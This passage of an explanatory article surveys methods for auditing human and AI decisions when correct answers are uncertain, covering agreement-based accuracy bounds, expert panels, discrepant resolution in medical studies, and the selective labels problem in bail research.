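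The office can't use disagreement between two officials to tell which group suffers more mistakes, because officials who make the same mistake agree. They might disagree on 20% of claims from group A and only 5% from group B, yet make more mistakes in group B because they both refuse the same deserving people.

*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this reasoning to questions with more than two answers, using only the number of times each grader gave each answer. Its example comes from MT-Bench, a dataset in which people and language models compare two chatbots' responses and choose *a*, *b* or a tie. On 25 pairs of responses, the dataset's creators chose *a* 5 times, *b* 10 times and a tie 10 times. The language model GPT-4 chose *a* 4 times, *b* 18 times and a tie 3 times.

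At least one of the two graders, GPT-4 or the creators, was right no more than two-thirds of the time on pairs where a was correct, on pairs where b was correct, or on real ties. If both had exceeded two-thirds in all three groups, a could be correct for at most 5 pairs, because GPT-4 chose it only 4 times. Similarly, b could be correct for at most 14, because the creators chose it only 10 times, and there could be at most 4 real ties, because GPT-4 called only 3. Those limits add up to 23 pairs, but there were 25.

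Corrada-Emmanuel reports a stronger result, that the totals rule out anything above 46%, but this appears to be a mistake. If the correct answer was a for 6 pairs, b for 15 and a tie for 4, the published totals would allow both graders to be right at least two-thirds of the time on each answer.

Human experts agree on only about 80% of MT-Bench comparisons. Corrada-Emmanuel proposes that researchers who build an answer key from such judgements should report how accurate the experts could be, given how they disagreed. This method can show that something is wrong, but not what. It does not detect the error when graders agree on a wrong answer, a weakness that *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) compares to that of error-correcting codes, which detect only some errors. It also cannot show that a question has a correct answer.

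### Estimating accuracy from agreement

With stronger assumptions, an auditor can estimate each decider's accuracy. According to *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023), machine-learning researchers took up this problem after Dawid and Skene considered in 1979 how to rate doctors who had reviewed the same patient files. Epidemiologists often follow Hui and Walter, who worked out when a study of several imperfect tests contains enough information to estimate each test's accuracy.

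The calculation needs at least as many observed quantities as unknown ones. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* (Lewis and Torgerson, 2012) explains how to count them. Each decider adds two unknowns, its accuracy on deserving claims and its accuracy on undeserving ones. Each population of claims adds one more, the share that are deserving. Two deciders can produce four patterns of answers (both grant, both refuse, and two ways to disagree), but the shares of these patterns must add up to 100%, so they supply only three independent numbers.

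| Design | Unknown quantities | Observed quantities |
|---|---|---|
| One decider, one population | 3 | 1 |
| Two deciders, one population | 5 | 3 |
| Three deciders, one population | 7 | 7 |
| Two deciders, two populations | 6 | 6 |

Three deciders are therefore enough, if their errors are independent once the correct decision is fixed. A simplified case shows how the calculation works. Suppose that each decider is as accurate on deserving claims as on undeserving ones, and let x be twice the decider's accuracy minus 1, so that x is 0 for someone who tosses a coin and 1 for someone who is always right. Two deciders will agree on a share (1 + x₁x₂) ÷ 2 of claims. If the first and second agree on 74% of claims, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%, then:

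- x₁x₂ = 0.48
- x₁x₃ = 0.32
- x₂x₃ = 0.24

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives x₁² = 0.64, so x₁ is 0.8 and the first decider is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for the second and 70% for the third.

But x₁ could also be −0.8, which has the same square. Deciders who were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree with one another exactly as often. The auditor has to assume that the deciders are right more often than wrong, and cannot confirm this from the data.

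Independence is a harder assumption to defend. Suppose the three deciders are an official who is right 80% of the time, a system that learned to copy that official perfectly, and an independent reviewer who is right 90% of the time. The official and the system agree on every claim, and each agrees with the reviewer on 74%. The calculation then gives an accuracy of 100% for the official and the system and 74% for the reviewer, which ranks the most accurate decider last. A real system would copy its training data less faithfully, which would reduce the distortion, but the calculation would still overrate the official and the system and underrate the reviewer.

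Deciders can also share errors without any contact with each other. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* notes that medical tests often measure the same substance, and that all of them may work less well on mild cases. Similarly, some benefit claims, such as those with missing papers, are probably harder for both officials and software to decide correctly.

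An auditor can add shared errors to the model, but each pair of deciders that may share them adds up to two unknowns, one for deserving claims and one for undeserving. With three deciders, one such pair could bring the total to nine unknowns, with only seven observed quantities. A fourth decider raises the number of observed quantities to 15, but the auditor must still work out which deciders share errors. Lewis and Torgerson describe Bayesian methods that add outside knowledge, such as a likely range for a test's accuracy. They warn that this knowledge needs robust justification because it can strongly influence the result.

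Hui and Walter's design, which uses two populations in place of a third decider, assumes that each test is equally accurate in both populations, as *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* explains. If the populations are the two groups in a fairness audit, the auditor is assuming that accuracy doesn't differ between the groups, which is what the audit is meant to test. The auditor could instead analyse each group separately and use two regions as the populations, but the regions must have different shares of deserving claims. Lewis and Torgerson point out that the method can perform very poorly when those shares are similar.

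Corrada-Emmanuel's 2023 paper gives an exact solution for three deciders whose errors are independent, based on all eight patterns of their answers. When the errors are not independent, the solution can produce impossible numbers, which allows an auditor to detect some failures of independence.

Corrada-Emmanuel tested this method on three sets of 1,000 items, each with 400 items in one class and 600 in the other. On artificial data, it estimated 362 items in the smaller class, closer than the 443 from majority voting. On a dataset that fairness researchers often use, correlated errors made the method return an imaginary number, which was the intended warning. On another sample from that dataset, it returned a real number that was badly wrong, putting 211 items in the smaller class. It also estimated one classifier's accuracy on that class at about 80%, when the true figure was 55.5%.

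An estimate that is an irrational number is a stricter warning sign, since the true shares in a finite test are always ratios of whole numbers. But irrational numbers appeared in both the good run and the bad one, so an auditor cannot use this sign to decide which estimates to use.

### Certifying that a system beats the average person

Accuracy can sometimes be bounded even when it can't be estimated exactly. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) calculates an upper bound on the average accuracy of the people who labelled a dataset and a lower bound on the accuracy of a system. If the system's lower bound is higher than the labellers' upper bound, the system is more accurate than the average labeller.

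The ceiling on people's average accuracy comes from how often they agree. Two people who are each right 90% of the time, independently, are both right on 81% of cases, and may also agree on some wrong answers. So if people agree 81% of the time, their average accuracy can be at most 90%, the square root of 0.81. Xu and colleagues assume that one person being right does not make another less likely to be right. Shared errors raise agreement, so the ceiling is higher than necessary but still valid.

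The floor on the system's accuracy is the rate at which it agrees with the people's combined answer, such as a majority vote. This floor is valid only if, when the combined answer is wrong, the system is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. For a yes-or-no decision, the system has to be right in more than half of those cases.

Xu and colleagues tested both assumptions on pictures whose correct answers they knew. Ten online workers named the most common colour in 100 pictures of coloured objects and the most common shape in another 100. Their average accuracy was 83.6% on colours and 54.2% on shapes. Both assumptions held, though only narrowly in one case, where the weaker of two models was right on 57.9% of the shape pictures that the workers' combined answer got wrong.

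Xu and colleagues then applied the method to language tasks whose only answer key was human labels. One task was to decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model SemBERT agreed with the majority of five labellers on 91.9% of 10,000 examples, above the upper limit of 90.4% on the average labeller's accuracy. Xu and colleagues were 99.99% confident that SemBERT was better than the average labeller. They were only 62% confident of this for the best model at judging whether a text was positive or negative, partly because that test set was much smaller.

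These confidence figures account for chance but not for a false assumption. The models in the picture tests had learned to detect and count objects, so nothing in their training would have led them to repeat the workers' mistakes. Language models trained on human labels may well repeat them. The copying system agrees with the officials on every claim in group B, so the calculated minimum for its accuracy would be 100%. Its true accuracy there is 90%, and it is wrong on all 100 claims that the officials got wrong. Xu and colleagues advise users to check the assumptions by collecting a small set of true labels. A benefit office would do best to collect them for the claims where its officials are most likely to have erred.

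### Challenging a system to show that it knows the rule

*Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators* (de Wynter, 2026; first posted in 2025) describes the "No-Data Algorithm", which tests an evaluator, such as a language model that grades other models' answers, without labels or a second opinion. The algorithm uses an idea from cryptography, where one party can convince another that it knows a secret by answering random challenges.

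The evaluator receives a case and a rubric of yes-or-no criteria. It must produce a similar case and commit to a label. A verifier then picks one of two checks at random. One compares the two cases criterion by criterion, and the other compares the rubric's overall output for each. An evaluator that is bluffing might prepare for one check but not both. De Wynter proves that a bluffing evaluator escapes detection through r rounds with probability (1/4)ʳ, or about 1.6% after three rounds.

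The proof assumes that the correct label follows from the rubric and a fixed rule for combining its criteria. In a benefit office, this might be true of an income test, but it would not be true of deciding whether a claimant had "good cause" for missing an appointment, unless the office first reduced good cause to a checklist.

In one experiment with strings of ones and zeros, a simple classifier passed the challenges for every case in the task it had learned and for 4.8% of cases in an unfamiliar one. OpenAI's o3-mini passed for 81.3% of cases in the first task and 28.0% in the second. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 judged chatbot responses in West Frisian, a language with very little labelled data. It passed for about 87% of cases under the rubric it had been set up to apply and about 1% under a different one.

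However, the simple classifier that passed every challenge was right on only 62.2% of cases. Passing showed that it was working on familiar kinds of cases, not that it decided them well. De Wynter acknowledges that the algorithm's results are only as good as the rubric. A system that faithfully applies an unfair rubric could pass every round.

### Auditing simulated cities

Researchers can also test the audit itself. In a simulation, they decide which systems are unfair, so they can count how often an audit is right. Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues did this in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (2026) for decisions about people in different neighbourhoods, such as offers of credit.

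The audit by Jafta and colleagues pairs people with similar qualifications who live in different places and measures how often the person in the area with more members of a protected group gets the worse outcome. This requires no record of correct decisions, but someone must first declare which qualifications make two people comparable and how much geographical variation in outcomes is legitimate. Jafta and colleagues want regulators to do this before anyone looks at the outcomes. The auditor then models where people live without using the outcomes, measures the disparity and its uncertainty, and compares the disparity with what a fair system would produce in the same city. The final report includes both the declarations and the verdict.

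Jafta and colleagues simulated cities of 800 residents each, using at least 500 cities for most comparisons. In some cities, outcomes clustered by area for harmless reasons, such as local job markets. These clusters sometimes coincided by chance with the areas where the protected group lived, which made a fair system look unfair. The audit was supposed to flag 5% of fair cities. When it made no allowance for harmless clustering, it flagged 15.9%. When it used a fixed threshold taken from cities without clustering, it flagged up to 21.0%. Setting the threshold separately for each city lowered the rate to between 3.4% and 6.2%.

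A fixed threshold fails because the right threshold differs between cities. The fixed threshold of 0.0441 misclassified both City A, which was fair but scored above it at 0.0468, and City B, which was unfair but scored below it at 0.0405. The cities' own thresholds, 0.0508 for City A and 0.0396 for City B, classified both correctly.

Larger samples did not solve the problem. With 1,600 residents per city, the fixed threshold still flagged 17.8% of fair cities. The audit that ignored clustering flagged more fair cities as the number of residents grew, from 11.0% with 400 residents to 21.4% with 1,600, because its model of a fair city was incorrect and more data made departures from that model easier to detect.

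The declaration about legitimate variation also strongly affects how many unfair cities the audit detects. Even when Jafta and colleagues gave the audit the true qualifications and neighbourhood make-up, it detected 46.6% of unfair cities under the declaration they preferred and 14.6% under one that accepted finer local differences as legitimate. No amount of outcome data can show which declaration is right. When the audit had to estimate qualifications and neighbourhood make-up, as a real audit would, it detected only 22.4% of unfair cities, so Jafta and colleagues warn regulators that a pass is weak evidence of fairness.

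## Audits that take human decisions or expert panels as correct

Many evaluators treat the judgement of one person or a panel as correct. A 2025 review of 137 studies of language models that give health advice found that 65% relied entirely on the investigators' own opinions instead of clinical guidelines, according to *Establishing AI-driven evaluation standards and human-in-the-loop guidance for digital first aid education*. In dentistry, the systematic review *Fractal Analysis and Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Detection of Periodontal Bone Loss* (2026) found that most of the AI studies it covered used the judgement of dentists, radiologists or other clinicians as their benchmark, and that six did not clearly specify one.

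### Five AI tools in one hospital

Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, followed the radiology department of a large US hospital for 11 months in 2019 while its managers, mostly practising radiologists, considered five AI tools. The developers of all five reported high accuracy, usually as the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a random case with the condition than to a random case without it. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect tool. The hospital then ran its own trials with its own labels.

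| Tool | Developers' labels | Reported accuracy | Hospital's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour outlines | outlines by one of four experts, revised by a neuroradiologist | 0.79 to 0.91 (match with the experts' outlines) | one senior neuroradiologist |
| Bone age from hand X-rays | average of three paediatric radiologists | 0.989 | average of two paediatric radiologists |
| Chest X-ray triage | four radiologists | 0.85 to 0.97, depending on the disease | consensus of two senior chest radiologists |
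| Mammograms | biopsy results | 0.93 | mostly one radiologist's opinion |
| Breast ultrasound | laboratory results, or a doctor's diagnosis after a year | 0.88 | mostly one radiologist's opinion |

All five tools did worse than the managers expected. One manager complained that the tumour tool's outline included half the scalp. But when the managers projected one of the hospital's own outlines on a screen, they found patchy areas in that too, and disagreed about how they would have drawn it. The bone-age team realised that it did not know how consistent its own readers were. Another manager said they did not know whether the radiologist was right.

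The managers also found that radiologists who read mammograms for the evaluation had not looked at the patients' earlier images. The developers wanted people and software to have the same information, but radiologists regard skipping those images as malpractice. Such a comparison can make software look better by preventing radiologists from working properly.

Lebovitz and colleagues conclude that labels record experts' answers but leave out the practices that experts use to cope with uncertainty. The trials give less support to the idea that the tools were poor, because when a tool disagreed with the hospital's labels, either could have been wrong. This is especially true of the two breast tools, which the hospital checked mainly against a single radiologist's judgment, a weaker benchmark than the biopsies or follow-up behind the developers' published figures.

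The managers went on exploring three tools and remained unsure about the two for breast cancer. They were willing to tolerate errors from the triage tool because it only changed the order in which radiologists read the X-rays. They kept the tumour tool because they thought almost anything would be better than their existing method of measuring tumours. Without a trustworthy accuracy figure, they had to weigh how serious a mistake would be and how bad the alternative was.

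### A gap that came from the labels

Poor labels can also create a difference between groups. In *Who Decides if AI is Fair?*, Mishra and Gorana (2021) set out to repeat an American audit of speech-recognition software that had found error rates of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. They recorded 112 students from urban and rural India, who all spoke English as a second language. They then compared freelancers' transcripts of the recordings with the output of software from Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

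The measure was the word error rate:

word error rate = (substituted words + missing words + added words) ÷ words in the human transcript

The software appeared much less accurate for rural speakers than for urban ones when it was judged against the transcribers' original work. The research team then corrected the transcripts in two rounds, first undoing paraphrases and grammatical corrections, then restoring details such as "umm" and half-finished words. Against the corrected transcripts, the gap disappeared, and the error rate for all three companies' software fell to about 0.1, the level the industry recommends.

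The rural students made more grammatical mistakes, and the transcribers, who lived in cities, corrected them automatically even though they had been told not to. Suppose a student says "she go to market yesterday" and the software writes exactly that. If the transcriber writes "she went to the market yesterday", the software is counted as having one substituted word and one missing word out of six, so its measured error rate is 33% although it made no mistakes.

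This is a real example of the problem in the invented benefit office, where an audit attributed its benchmark's errors to a flawless system. It was unusually easy to fix because the team could replay the recordings, whereas a benefit office has no recording of the correct decision. The result does not show that the American gap was false, which would require checking the American transcripts.

### Policy experts as the benchmark at Facebook

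In *Fairness On The Ground*, Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021) explain how Facebook can check the people who judge whether posts break its rules, using bullying as their example. An expert in the written policy judges whether some of the same posts break it, and the expert's answer counts as correct.

This benchmark is suited only to testing whether reviewers apply the policy as written. Bakalar and colleagues treat the fairness of the policy as a separate question. The design would also miss bias in how an expert reads the policy, because nobody checks the expert.

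Bakalar and colleagues advise against comparing reviewers' error rates between groups, because those rates depend heavily on how many easy posts each group has. A group that posts many birthday greetings will have a low false positive rate even if reviewers are harsh about its doubtful posts. Instead, Bakalar and colleagues use signal detection theory, a model of human decisions from psychology, to estimate how suspicious a post must look before a reviewer says "yes".

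The model assumes that each post gives the reviewer an impression of some strength. Impressions of harmless posts follow a bell curve centred on 0, and impressions of violating posts follow a bell curve of the same width centred on d. A reviewer says "yes" to any post whose impression is stronger than a threshold t. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, then:

- false positive rate = 1 − Φ(t)
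- false negative rate = Φ(t − d)

The two error rates therefore determine t and d. With p, the share of posts that break the policy, they also determine how likely a post exactly at the threshold is to be a violation:

chance of a violation at the threshold = 1 ÷ [1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p) × exp(d²/2 − td)]

Suppose reviewers wrongly remove 10% of harmless posts and miss 20% of violations in both groups, which satisfies equalized odds. Then t is about 1.28 and d about 2.12. If 20% of group A's posts and 10% of group B's break the policy, reviewers remove a post from group A once the chance of a violation reaches about 29%, but remove one from group B once it reaches about 15%.

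The method depends on the shape of the bell curves. Bakalar and colleagues point out that it gives wrong answers if posts fall into three types: clearly harmless, clearly violating and ambiguous. They also cannot tell whether a small d means that posts are hard to judge or that reviewers are careless with one group. They report no results from the method.

### How panels are built

A single expert's judgments can reflect personal habits or a bad day, so evaluators often combine the views of several. In *Doctor's Orders*, a study of commercial software for chest X-rays, radiologists read each patient's images independently, filled in structured forms, and then met to settle their disagreements. They had to re-evaluate 203 of 477 patients (43%). If the researchers had relied on one radiologist, many labels would have depended on which one they picked.

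Each step in building a panel removes some kinds of error and leaves others.

| Step | What it can remove | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on separate readings | individual slips and habits | mistakes that most members make |
| Discussion | oversights that at least one member noticed | shared beliefs, and deference to senior or confident members |
| Hiding the system's answer and the original decision | the temptation to agree with them | mistakes that come from the same training |
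| Hiding the person's group | direct reactions to the group | clues to the group, and criteria that suit one group better |
| Extra tests or documents | mistakes caused by missing information | faults in the tests, and cases that nobody tests |

A majority vote helps most when the readers err independently, as in the Condorcet jury theorem. If three readers all misjudge the same 20% of cases, their majority vote is no more accurate than any one of them.

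Dong and colleagues reject votes as a benchmark for bias because everyone whose decisions are under suspicion may share the same stereotypes. They prefer a panel that works under better conditions, such as senior recruiters with unlimited time to assess each candidate. More time should reduce the biases that come from haste, but it will do less to correct a belief that senior recruiters hold as firmly as junior ones.

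When experts judge cases separately before discussing them, researchers can measure how often they disagree. In *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence for Gatekeeping in Referrals to Specialized Care*, two physicians assessed each referral separately, without seeing certain information, and discussed only those they disagreed on. The researchers then used the agreed answers to score both the AI and the human gatekeepers.

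In *Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT-4o in Analyzing Oral Mucosal Lesions*, a panel of five clinicians, each with more than 20 years of experience, deliberated together from the start and had to reach a unanimous diagnosis for each of 110 images. The researchers kept no record of individual opinions, so nobody can now tell whether the five agreed at once or one persuaded the other four.

A panel also has to be separate from the system under test. A 2025 commentary on *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* criticizes the study for counting the AI software's vote along with the radiologists' when it used the majority opinion to decide whether each animal's X-ray was abnormal. When the radiologists split evenly, the software's vote could break the tie, and its answer would then count as correct.

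### Agreement and accuracy

Medicine has a convention for reporting such results. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguishes a reference standard from any other method of comparison. According to the FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), which is not legally binding, researchers should proceed as follows:

1. If a reference standard exists, they should use it.
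2. If it is too expensive or difficult to use on everyone, they should use it on some patients and adjust the results.
3. If none exists, an expert panel may be able to construct one, ideally before anyone collects the first specimen and always independently of the new test's results.
4. If nobody can construct one, researchers should report how often the new test agrees with the comparison method, and should not call the result accuracy.

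In *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation*, Chen, Mermel and Liu (2021) apply the same convention to medical AI.

The FDA illustrates the difference with 220 invented patients who take both a new test and an older, imperfect one. Only the last two columns require a reference standard.

| New test | Older test | Patients | With the condition | Without it |
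|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |

The tests agree on 211 patients, or 95.9%, but both are wrong about seven of those. The new test is positive for 40 of the 44 patients who tested positive on the older test, so its "positive percent agreement" is 90.9%. The new test detects 44 of the 51 patients who have the condition, or 86.3%.

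Agreement also depends on how common the condition is. In the FDA's example, quadrupling the number of patients without the condition lowers positive percent agreement from 90.9% to 76.8%, even though both tests are as reliable as before. An auditor comparing two demographic groups could mistake a difference like this for unequal accuracy, as in the benefit office whose labels were equally good for both groups.

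The convention keeps researchers from claiming more than they know, but a profession can still trust its own judgment too much. The FDA says that "opinion and practice" in the medical, laboratory and regulatory community determine what counts as a reference standard. If radiologists accept a panel of radiologists as the best available method, researchers may report accuracy against that panel, even if it makes the same mistakes as the radiologists under test.

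### Asking patients instead of doctors

A whole profession can share an error, as the grading of knee X-rays shows. Radiologists rate the severity of osteoarthritis on a standard scale, the Kellgren-Lawrence grade. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), patients from disadvantaged racial and economic groups report more pain than other patients with the same grade, so some researchers suspected causes outside the knee, such as stress.

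A team that included Emma Pierson and Jure Leskovec tested whether the grade failed to measure something in the knee itself. They trained a neural network to use each X-ray to predict the pain the patient had reported. They trained it on 2,877 people and tested it on another 1,295, according to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*. They then measured how much of the racial gap in pain remained between patients whose knees looked equally bad.

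The radiologists' grades accounted for only 9% of the gap, while the network's predictions accounted for 43%. The X-rays therefore contained information related to the patients' pain that the grades had left out. The percentages do not show what that information was, and researchers have to rule out that a network is partly recognising a patient's race.

The team made progress by taking its labels from patients, who have information that radiologists lack. Patients know how much their knees hurt, although two patients may describe the same pain differently. Adding more radiologists would not have helped, because a panel that applied the same scale carefully would have produced the same kind of label, and software that copied the panel would have scored well. Few other decisions have a comparable source of labels. A benefit office, for example, cannot ask claimants to rule on their own claims.

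### Measuring bias with a few hundred trusted cases

Careful panels are expensive, so an organisation may have trusted labels for only a few hundred cases, and the people it wants to assess may never have decided any of those. Dong and colleagues propose a way to assess them anyway. Taking recruiters as the example, with selecting a candidate as the "yes", the method has four steps:

1. Train a separate model to predict each recruiter's past decisions.
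2. Adjust each model's cut-off for men and for women until the number of candidates it selects is the same multiple, c, of the number the recruiter selected in each group.
3. Run the models on the candidates whom the panel has assessed, to estimate what each recruiter would have decided.
4. Calculate the gap between the model's true positive rates for men and women, and divide it by c.

If c is 0.9 and the model selects 80% of the qualified men but 62% of the qualified women, the model's gap is 18 percentage points and the recruiter's estimated gap is 20. The second step is included because a model can add bias while learning to imitate someone.

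Dong and colleagues proved that the method recovers the true gap if each model has the right mathematical form for the recruiter's decisions. They also tested it in simulations that broke this assumption. They took real data on incomes, credit defaults, promotions and hospital readmissions, generated the correct answers, and created ten artificial decision makers for each dataset. The decision makers recognised about 95% of deserving men but between 50% and 90% of deserving women.

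With 100 trusted cases per group, the estimated gap was off by 5 to 13 percentage points on average, depending on the dataset and the type of bias. With 400 per group, the average error was 3 to 9 points. A model trained only on the trusted cases usually did worse, but did about as well in several of the tests on income data.

Estimates based on selection rates were off by 12 to 25 points, but part of that error comes from the units. If 20% of women are qualified and a recruiter overlooks an extra fifth of them, the true positive rate falls by 20 points and the selection rate by only 4. An auditor comparing selection rates would therefore seem to miss most of the bias even after detecting the problem.

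These tests used simulated decisions, and a real recruiter may be harder to imitate than a program. The method also assumes that recruiters and the panel see candidates from the same pool, which is false if managers send difficult cases to experienced staff. The estimate can only be as fair as the panel. If the panel rejects the same qualified women as the recruiter, those women count as unqualified and the estimate misses the recruiter's bias against them.

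### Answer keys that the system helps to revise

Language models now do some work that experts find hard to check. Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* concerns AI-written research reports, in which a single sentence may combine several sources. The company asked specialists with PhD-level expertise to verify claims from reports in their own fields, and secretly included some claims whose answers it already knew. Working alone, the specialists got 60.8% of those claims right, so a flawless fact-checker graded against their labels would have scored only 60.8%.

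Amazon's researchers responded with a procedure that they call "audit-then-score":

1. An AI fact-checker that disagrees with the current answer has to submit evidence and written reasons.
2. An auditor, who can be a human expert, compares them with the reasons for the current answer.
3. If the fact-checker has the stronger case, the auditor changes the answer.
4. The researchers score the fact-checker only after these changes.

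After four rounds, accuracy on the hidden claims had risen to 90.9%. The specialists were much better at comparing two arguments than at finding all the evidence themselves, a strong example of checking being easier than deciding. Amazon's own fact-checker, DeepFact-Eval, scored 83.4% on the resulting benchmark, compared with 69.1% for an earlier research system and 58.5% for the best conventional fact-checker.

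Medical statisticians call a similar practice discrepant resolution, and the FDA advises against using it to calculate accuracy. In its example of 220 patients, a new test and an older one disagreed about nine. A reference standard showed that the new test was right about eight of them. If researchers correct only those eight results from the older test, agreement between the tests rises from 95.9% to 99.5%. But both tests were also wrong about seven patients whom the researchers never checked, so the new test's real accuracy is 96.4%.

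Reopening only the disputed cases can turn disagreements into agreements but not the reverse, so the agreement rate can only rise. The FDA notes that even deciding the disputed cases by coin toss would raise it. With nine disputes, coin tosses would on average decide four or five in the new test's favour and raise agreement to about 98%.

Recent medical studies still recheck labels only where software and humans disagree. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* tested software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The researchers accepted every answer on which the software and the original report agreed, so any clot that both had missed counted as a correct negative. Two doctors reviewed the other cases and could see the software's answer as they did so.

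*Evaluating the potential of ChatGPT for patient identification* (2025) used a milder version. Two physicians decided in advance which patients were eligible for breast cancer trials, then re-examined any answer that differed from ChatGPT's or from those of a group of medical professionals. Human answers as well as software output could therefore prompt a correction, but the physicians were reviewing their own work, and an error shared by the physicians, the other professionals and ChatGPT would have stayed in the benchmark.

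Software can also influence labels by determining what people see. *ECCV Caption* (2022), which describes a benchmark for matching images with captions, warns of "model bias" when human checkers see only candidate labels that models have already judged correct. Similarly, the fact-checker in audit-then-score determines which answers are reviewed again, so any mistake it shares with the experts goes uncorrected.

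Amazon knew the answers to the hidden claims without relying on the dispute, a safeguard the lung study lacked. The rise to 90.9% is therefore good evidence that the revised answers were better, but it is weaker evidence about DeepFact-Eval's accuracy. If 9.1% of the whole benchmark is still wrong, a system that scores 83.4% could be right anywhere from 74.3% of the time, if it agreed with every wrong answer, to 92.5% of the time, if it was right wherever the benchmark was wrong.

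The lower figure becomes more plausible if the fact-checker sometimes persuaded an auditor to accept a false claim, because each time it did, the two would share another error. By the same calculation, the earlier research system could be right up to 78.2% of the time and the conventional fact-checker up to 67.6%. Even in the worst case, DeepFact-Eval would be more accurate than the conventional fact-checker, but it might not be more accurate than the earlier research system.

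A system is not independently tested on an answer it can change, however good its evidence. Auditors can reduce this problem by letting every competing system submit challenges, hiding which system wrote each argument, and re-examining a random sample of undisputed answers. For an unbiased estimate, the FDA requires something close to this re-examination, with a reference standard to settle the cases.

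Researchers could avoid the problem by scoring systems only on the hidden claims, provided no system had seen the answers. But this works only for claims whose answers researchers can establish in advance, and those may be easier than the claims the specialists needed help with.

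## Audits that take later events as the test of a decision

A judge who decides whether to release a defendant before trial is partly forecasting whether the defendant will return to court. If the defendant is released, researchers can check that forecast without asking a second judge. Lenders and employers make similar forecasts, so many researchers score both people and software by what happened after the decision.

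Later events are an appealing test of a decision because auditors can learn about them without relying on the judgement they distrust. A clerk can record a missed hearing without knowing the judge's opinion of the defendant. But the judge's decision affects which events the clerk can record, and a missed hearing may not be the only thing that should matter to the judge.

The main example here is bail, where jailing the defendant counts as a "yes". A false positive is a jailed defendant who would have appeared in court if released, and a false negative is a released defendant who fails to appear.

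### Outcomes that nobody sees

Courts learn how defendants behave on bail only if a judge releases them, and a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. D’Amour (2025) writes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the evaluation data come from the decision system that people want to improve.

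Suppose a judge hears 1,000 cases and releases 700 defendants, of whom 105 miss court. Half of the table is blank:

| | Would miss court | Would come back |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge jails 300** | unknown | unknown |
| **Judge releases 700** | 105 | 595 |

If all 300 jailed defendants would have returned to court, the judge's false positive rate is 300 ÷ 895, or 33.5%, and the true positive rate is zero. If none of them would have, the false positive rate is zero and the true positive rate is 300 ÷ 405, or 74.1%. The court's records are consistent with both cases.

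When software would release somebody whom the judge jailed, an audit likewise cannot observe how that person would have behaved if released. One way to fill this gap is to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded characteristics. According to *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi 2026), Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac made a version of this assumption in a study of a sentencing tool in Virginia. But judges also see things that the file leaves out, such as a gang tattoo or an expression of remorse. If judges use these clues well, the people they jail are riskier than released defendants with similar files, and the assumption makes a lenient algorithm look safer than it is.

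### The contraction method

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, proposed a way to compare judges with an algorithm without guessing at the missing outcomes. Their method, called contraction, relies on the fact that some judges are more lenient than others:

1. Find the judge who releases the largest share of defendants.
2. Take the defendants whom that judge released, since the court knows how they behaved.
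3. Rank them by the risk that the algorithm predicts.
4. Remove the riskiest from the released group, as if the algorithm had jailed them, until the share released matches that of a stricter judge.
5. Count the missed hearings among those who remain, and compare them with the stricter judge's.

In an invented example, the lenient judge hears 1,000 cases and releases 900 defendants, of whom 180 miss court. A stricter judge hears 1,000 similar cases and releases 800, of whom 150 miss court. The algorithm picks the 100 riskiest of the lenient judge's 900, of whom 60 missed court, according to the records. Of the remaining 800, 120 missed court. By jailing 100 more people than the lenient judge, the stricter judge prevented 30 missed hearings, and the algorithm would have prevented 60.

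The method works because the algorithm jails only people whom a judge released, so the court already knows what they did after release. It cannot show what would happen if the algorithm released people whom the lenient judge jailed. The judges must have comparable caseloads, which random assignment provides, and the lenient judge must have handled enough cases to make the count reliable.

The example tests the lenient judge and the algorithm together, because the judge chose the first 100 people to jail. Alone, the algorithm might have released 30 of those 100 and jailed 130 of the other 900. If 75 of the 130 had missed court, the algorithm's released group would include 105 people known to have missed court, plus up to 30 more whose behaviour nobody saw because the judge had jailed them. The total would be between 105 and 135, so the algorithm would still do better than the stricter judge.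 If the algorithm and the lenient judge disagreed more about whom to jail, the range could easily include 150.

Contraction is less useful for auditing fairness. In the first version of the example, the auditor knows that 40 of the 100 people the algorithm added to the jail would have come back. But nobody knows how many of the 100 people the lenient judge jailed would have come back, and the false positive rate for each group depends on that number.

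### The New York bail study

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) applied this reasoning to pretrial release in New York City. They trained an algorithm on the recorded facts of each case, mainly to predict whether a defendant would fail to appear in court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that bail suited the study because the law allows judges to consider only risk. A judge who jails a low-risk defendant therefore can't justify the decision by saying the defendant deserved jail.

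Because the courts had assigned cases to judges at random, Kleinberg and colleagues could use the defendants released by lenient judges to estimate how those jailed by stricter judges would have behaved. They could not do this for defendants whom even the most lenient judges had jailed, so they simulated those defendants' outcomes under several assumptions about what the judges might have noticed.

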